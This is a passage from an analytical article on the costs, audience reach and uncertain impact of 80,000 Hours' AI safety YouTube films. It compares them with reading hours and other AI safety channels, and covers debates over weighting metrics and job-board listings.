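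Luck may account for much of the rest. Before the second film came out, Messinger expected "a lot of regression to the mean": exceptional results usually owe something to chance, so the next one will tend to be more ordinary even if the team works just as well. The second film's success makes it hard to call the first a fluke. But both films told a story, looked expensive and ran for over half an hour, so comparing them cannot show which of these features attracted viewers. The team has not tested this by releasing a cheap film or a straightforward explainer on the channel, so its explanation of the gap remains a guess.

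The effect of outside promotion is just as hard to isolate. 80,000 Hours sent its newsletter to 500,000 people when the first film came out, and other creators pointed their audiences to it. The click-through rate then rose over time. Messinger takes this as a sign that strangers who found the film through YouTube liked it even more than the first viewers did, many of whom had come from the newsletter. But the rise may also have come from the thumbnails, which the team was replacing with better ones during the same period.

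The second film had a more famous supporter in Hank Green, a popular science YouTuber, who told his followers to watch it twice "so that YouTube knows to show it to every person on the internet". He had not recommended anyone else's channel in that way for a year. Messinger found no noticeable rise in views afterwards. She guesses that he brought in subscribers, because many commenters said they had subscribed on his recommendation, but she saw no obvious jump in the subscriber graph either.

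One commenter wondered whether YouTube had limited the second film's reach because of its violent and sexual subject matter. The film did not appear on YouTube's "hype" leaderboard, which ranks videos by viewers' votes, even though it had enough votes to qualify. But it had plenty of views and a normal number of comments for its size, so Messinger doubts that YouTube suppressed it much.

The team now wants to reach people who would not find the films on YouTube in English. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours was looking for someone to help bring the films to international audiences, including on the Chinese platforms Bilibili and WeChat, and to develop a second channel and an online community for viewers. Soon after the first launch, a forum commenter had suggested sister channels in other languages, citing the science channel Kurzgesagt, whose German and Spanish versions each had about two million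 subscribers, compared with 24 million for the English one.

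## What an hour of viewing costs and is worth beside an hour of reading

Once a film is finished, each extra viewer costs the team almost nothing, so the cost of an hour of viewing depends mostly on how popular the film is. Messinger put the total cost of the first film at about $160,000 and the second at about $174,000. Direct costs such as crew, studios and props accounted for $50,000 and $64,000 of those totals. The other $110,000 for each film is the value she placed on about 450 hours of staff time. She assumed the second film took as many hours as the first, without asking her colleagues again.

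She reported that by December 2025 the first film had cost $0.11 per watch hour and the second $0.39. The rounded totals give about $0.42 for the second film, so one of her inputs must differ slightly from the published figure.

The staff costs are the least certain. They work out at about $244 an hour, which presumably covers overheads as well as pay. But 450 hours of staff time looks low for a nine-week production, since two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in 720. Floyd had earlier given a total of $126,000 for the first film, with almost the same direct costs but only about $75,000 for staff. That total works out at $0.09 per hour of viewing.

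Audience size matters far more than any of this. If the first film had drawn only the 15,000 to 50,000 views the team expected, and people had watched for as long as the real viewers did, each hour of viewing would have cost between $20 and $68. The team has not published a cost for the third film, which had passed a million views by May 2026. If it cost as much as the second and held viewers for as long, an hour of viewing had cost a little over $1 by then, though the long writing period probably made the film more expensive.

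### What an hour of reading costs

80,000 Hours does not publish a cost per hour for its website. According to 80,000 Hours, the site had 6.6 million visits in 2024, and reading time averaged about a minute and a half per visit. People spent about nine times as many hours watching the first film in under six months as they spent reading the website in all of 2024.

The 80,000 Hours newsletter had 562,535 subscribers at the end of 2024, twice as many as two years earlier, but the organisation does not include it in its count of "engagement hours". Many of those subscribers came through advertising. When the marketing team cut back on advertising in the second half of 2025, the newsletter grew more slowly and visits to the website fell, according to the organisation's half-year update. The channel released its first two films in the same six months, but any traffic they sent to the site did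 not make up for the loss.

In a comment on a forum copy of the *80,000 Hours review* (2025), Vasco Grilo divided the organisation's whole budget by the hours people spent with its content. He got $14.90 an hour for 2022 and $18 for 2024. These figures probably overstate the cost of an hour of reading, because the budget also pays for career advice, the job board and headhunting, but the total hours exclude time people spend on those.

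A cruder estimate uses the size of the web team, which had six of the organisation's 50 staff in early 2026. If the team accounted for the same share of the 2024 budget, an hour of reading cost about $8. That is about 70 times the cost of an hour of viewing for the first film, and about 20 times the cost for the second.

### How many hours of viewing equal an hour of reading

Messinger thinks reasonable estimates of what an hour of viewing is worth range from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour on the website. She bases this range on guesses that viewers fit the target audience less well than readers and pay less attention, but are more often people the organisation would otherwise have missed.

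She does not show a calculation, but uncertainty about the audience could make the range that wide. Suppose a viewer is a twentieth as likely as a reader to be in the target audience, takes in half as much per hour, and is twice as likely to be someone the organisation would otherwise have missed. Multiplying these makes an hour of viewing worth 1/20 of an hour of reading. If a viewer is instead 1/200 as likely to be in the target audience, the answer is 1/200, and nobody has good enough data on the audience to choose between the two guesses.

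The table converts each film's cost into the cost of producing as much value as one hour of reading.

| Value of a watch hour | First film | Second film |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a reading hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| 1/3 of a reading hour | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| 1/30 of a reading hour | $3.30 | $11.70 |
| 1/300 of a reading hour | $33 | $117 |

Messinger says that even at 1/300, the cost is "on the lower end of the range" of other programmes that the organisation considers worthwhile, but she doesn't name them. At $33, the first film would be a worse buy than the average hour of the organisation's content, at $18, and the second would be much worse. She may have been thinking of one-to-one advice, where an hour must cost far more, but if so, the comparison is little help in deciding whether to make films or write articles.

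The totals also depend on how viewing is weighted against reading. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that its engagement hours so far that year were more than double those for all of 2024, mainly because of video. That total counts an hour of viewing the same as an hour of reading. If a watch hour is worth 1/3 of a reading hour, the first film produced the equivalent of about 467,000 reading hours, three times the website's total for 2024. At 1/300, it produced the equivalent of fewer than 5,000, or 3% of the website's total.

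The organisation's disappointing experience with advertising is a reason to favour the lower values, at least for career changes. But people who choose to watch a long film are probably more interested than people who see an advertisement, so that experience may only partly apply to the films.

The comparison with reading works less well for the channel's other aims, such as making AI risk a more respectable subject. Messinger mentions someone who interviews important people and said the first film was the one thing that had "cut through". Two people at Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers, said they would recommend it to a friend who would read or watch only one thing on the subject. Viewers like these would hardly affect an average value per hour.

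### A common unit for AI safety channels

In September 2025, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare the channel with others on the same subject. Chen works at Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects, including AI safety videos, and Abramovitch helps to choose what it funds. They wanted to do for AI safety something like what GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does for global health. Abramovitch proposed this measure:

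quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. The other three are his judgements of quality:

- **Qa, the audience.** A person chosen at random from the whole world counts as 1. The number rises for people with more influence, more resources or a career decision ahead of them, and Abramovitch expected most values to fall between 1 and 10.
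- **Qf, fidelity.** This covers how important the message is and how well it comes across, compared with the average AI safety video by Robert Miles, a long-established YouTuber. If an evaluator would trade two minutes of a film for one minute of Miles, the film gets 0.5.
- **Qm, alignment with the evaluator's values.** This runs from 1, for the message the evaluator most wants people to hear, to −1 for its opposite.

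Abramovitch then divided the result by cost, including the value of unpaid work and subtracting income from advertisements and sponsors. For channels that sent him no data, he took views and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watched 33% of each video. Floyd sent him the channel's real viewing data and its costs.

Abramovitch found that good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He compared this with buying attention directly. Paying people the average global income of about $6 an hour to watch videos would get 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube would get about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also get about 8, or 24 if each American viewer counts as three people.

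AI in Context does well on raw viewing minutes per dollar. The first film's 1.4 million watch hours work out to about 525 minutes per dollar using Messinger's cost figure, or 670 using Floyd's, and the second film got about 145. Abramovitch rated every channel's audience at least 2 and AI in Context's fidelity about 0.5, so the adjusted figures would be at least as high as the raw ones for someone who fully agrees with the channel's message.

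Chen said they might have guessed beforehand that many cheap videos would be the best value. The channel still scored well after spending more than $100,000 on one film, while others spent $10,000 to $20,000 per video. But that result depended on a single hit, and a commenter suggested giving less weight to the averages of channels with few videos.

The benchmarks of 8 and 10 minutes are also less comparable than they look, because they leave out quality weights and the cost of making the videos. A minute watched by someone sitting through an advertisement to get to something else is probably worth less than a minute watched by someone who chose the film. Even so, both of the channel's films beat the benchmarks more than tenfold, so they are clearly a cheaper way to get people to watch than paying for advertising.

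### The dispute over the weights

Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos and interviews under the name The Inside View, had several objections, some of them about data. He said Abramovitch had underestimated the viewing time of Trazzi's TikTok clips about tenfold, and had counted views of the Future of Life Institute's entire YouTube channel as views of its podcast. He also thought 33% was far too high for the share of a podcast that viewers watch, since the average for his own most popular ones was 12%.

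Abramovitch replied that he had asked Trazzi for viewing time but received only view counts. He agreed that the institute's figures were very uncertain. He stood by his estimate of Trazzi's costs because he had included both unpaid and funded weeks of work in every creator's costs. He argued that a channel could otherwise look efficient for a while by not paying its staff.

Trazzi eventually accepted a cost of $26,000 for the clips, or 160 viewer minutes per dollar before weighting. Abramovitch had given the clips an overall quality of 0.1, which reduces that figure to 16. Trazzi gave them 1, having halved his first estimate of their fidelity after another commenter called it unreasonable. Both men knew the field well, yet their scores for the same clips differed by a factor of ten. Trazzi had an obvious interest in a higher score, but Abramovitch's weights were not much better supported.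 He had rated Miles's audience at 12, against 4 for the animated channel Rational Animations, largely because nearly everyone he asked to name an AI safety YouTuber mentioned Miles first. Most of the 50 or so people he asked were at a San Francisco workspace or a regular social event.

Chen and Abramovitch invited readers to copy their spreadsheet and put in their own weights, and Chen did not expect people to agree on quality. This makes the method more useful for showing where people disagree than for ranking channels, unless one channel is so far ahead that no plausible weights would change the order.

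Trazzi's more important objection was that viewing time is the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act. He pointed to a small channel called Siliconversations, whose video about emailing politicians led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A collaboration between Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI got 1.4 million views but, as far as he knew, many fewer emails. Trazzi thought the smaller channel did better because its whole video was about sending the email. He proposed measuring successful calls to action per view instead of minutes.

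Abramovitch answered that people often need one to three years of contact with these ideas before they make a big career change, so watch time is a reasonable proxy for progress towards one. Trazzi partly agreed, and said that counting immediate actions could be short-sighted. Another commenter doubted that a viewer's hundredth minute is worth nearly as much as the first. Abramovitch thought the value fell only slightly, and it would have to fall a lot before long films lost their advantage over short clips.

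Counting actions would still require weights, since someone has to decide how many emails are worth one career change, but it would at least be based on what viewers did. It would also be a harder test for AI in Context, because the first film gives its advice on what to do only at the end, long after the average viewer has stopped watching.

### Where the films send people

The commenter who followed the first film's links to jobs at leading AI companies estimated that if 1% of viewers considered changing careers, tens of thousands of people might take the same route. He suggested labelling such jobs as high-risk and keeping them out of the top places in the week of a launch. He also suggested sending applicants through the organisation's article on whether to work at AI companies, or having them answer a short questionnaire first, as investors do before buying a risky asset.

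Another commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to stop listing these jobs. He saw no serious reason to think anyone could keep superintelligence aligned with human values in the long run, and concluded that safety work at the companies just gives people a false sense of security. Someone else replied that the danger was exactly why people who care about safety should take the jobs.

The job board's representative said the board would not list a job it considered harmful in the hope that a well-meaning applicant would do less damage than somebody else. It also would not list a job that a person had to do badly in order to do good. It might list a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse but one of the board's own users would make it better, though he could not think of an example. This last case depends on users being better informed about AI risk than most people who arrive from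 YouTube.

The two sides are unlikely to agree on whether safety staff can change these companies from within. Clearer labels would be worth having either way, because they would take little effort and 80,000 Hours already accepts that the choice is difficult enough to need a long article.

Messinger and Floyd said they had tried harder to make the next steps clear for the third film. Its landing page, launched in March 2026, sorts visitors by whether they want more context, more skills or a list of opportunities. One commenter asked for more suggestions for people who will not work in AI safety, such as where to donate or how to meet other concerned people. Such people must make up most of an audience of millions, so a page built mainly around careers gives many of them little to do except keep learning.

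### The missing measure of impact

In January 2026, a forum reader who works on animal welfare asked Messinger what the team was evaluating the films for. She thought the published figures were a good start if the goal was awareness, but that a film meant to start public discussion or get people to contact politicians would need a different call to action. Messinger replied that the reader was basically right and that "we don't know how much impact we're having". She called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to know more within a quarter or two.

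80,000 Hours had not published an answer in its *Organisational reviews* by September 2026, when the newest entry still covered the second half of 2025. Messinger did not mention one in her later forum comments, the latest from October.

In early 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that it had learned of about 181 new placements from 91 employers who replied to its job board survey. The employers also said the board was sending them more weak candidates than in 2024. A much larger audience from YouTube could explain this, but so could a harder job market or applications written with AI. The published results do not include how many applicants had seen one of the channel's films.

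80,000 Hours could collect better evidence without much difficulty by asking people who apply for advice whether they have seen one of the films, then comparing what viewers and other applicants go on to do. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about existential risks, surveys people before and after they see an article or video. It reported that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and still held the new view later.

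A Manifund proposal to study about 50 AI safety videos asked for $14,800, less than a tenth of what the channel spent on its first film. The study would pay people $40 an hour to attend screenings, and would test whether YouTube's engagement figures predict real curiosity and further learning.
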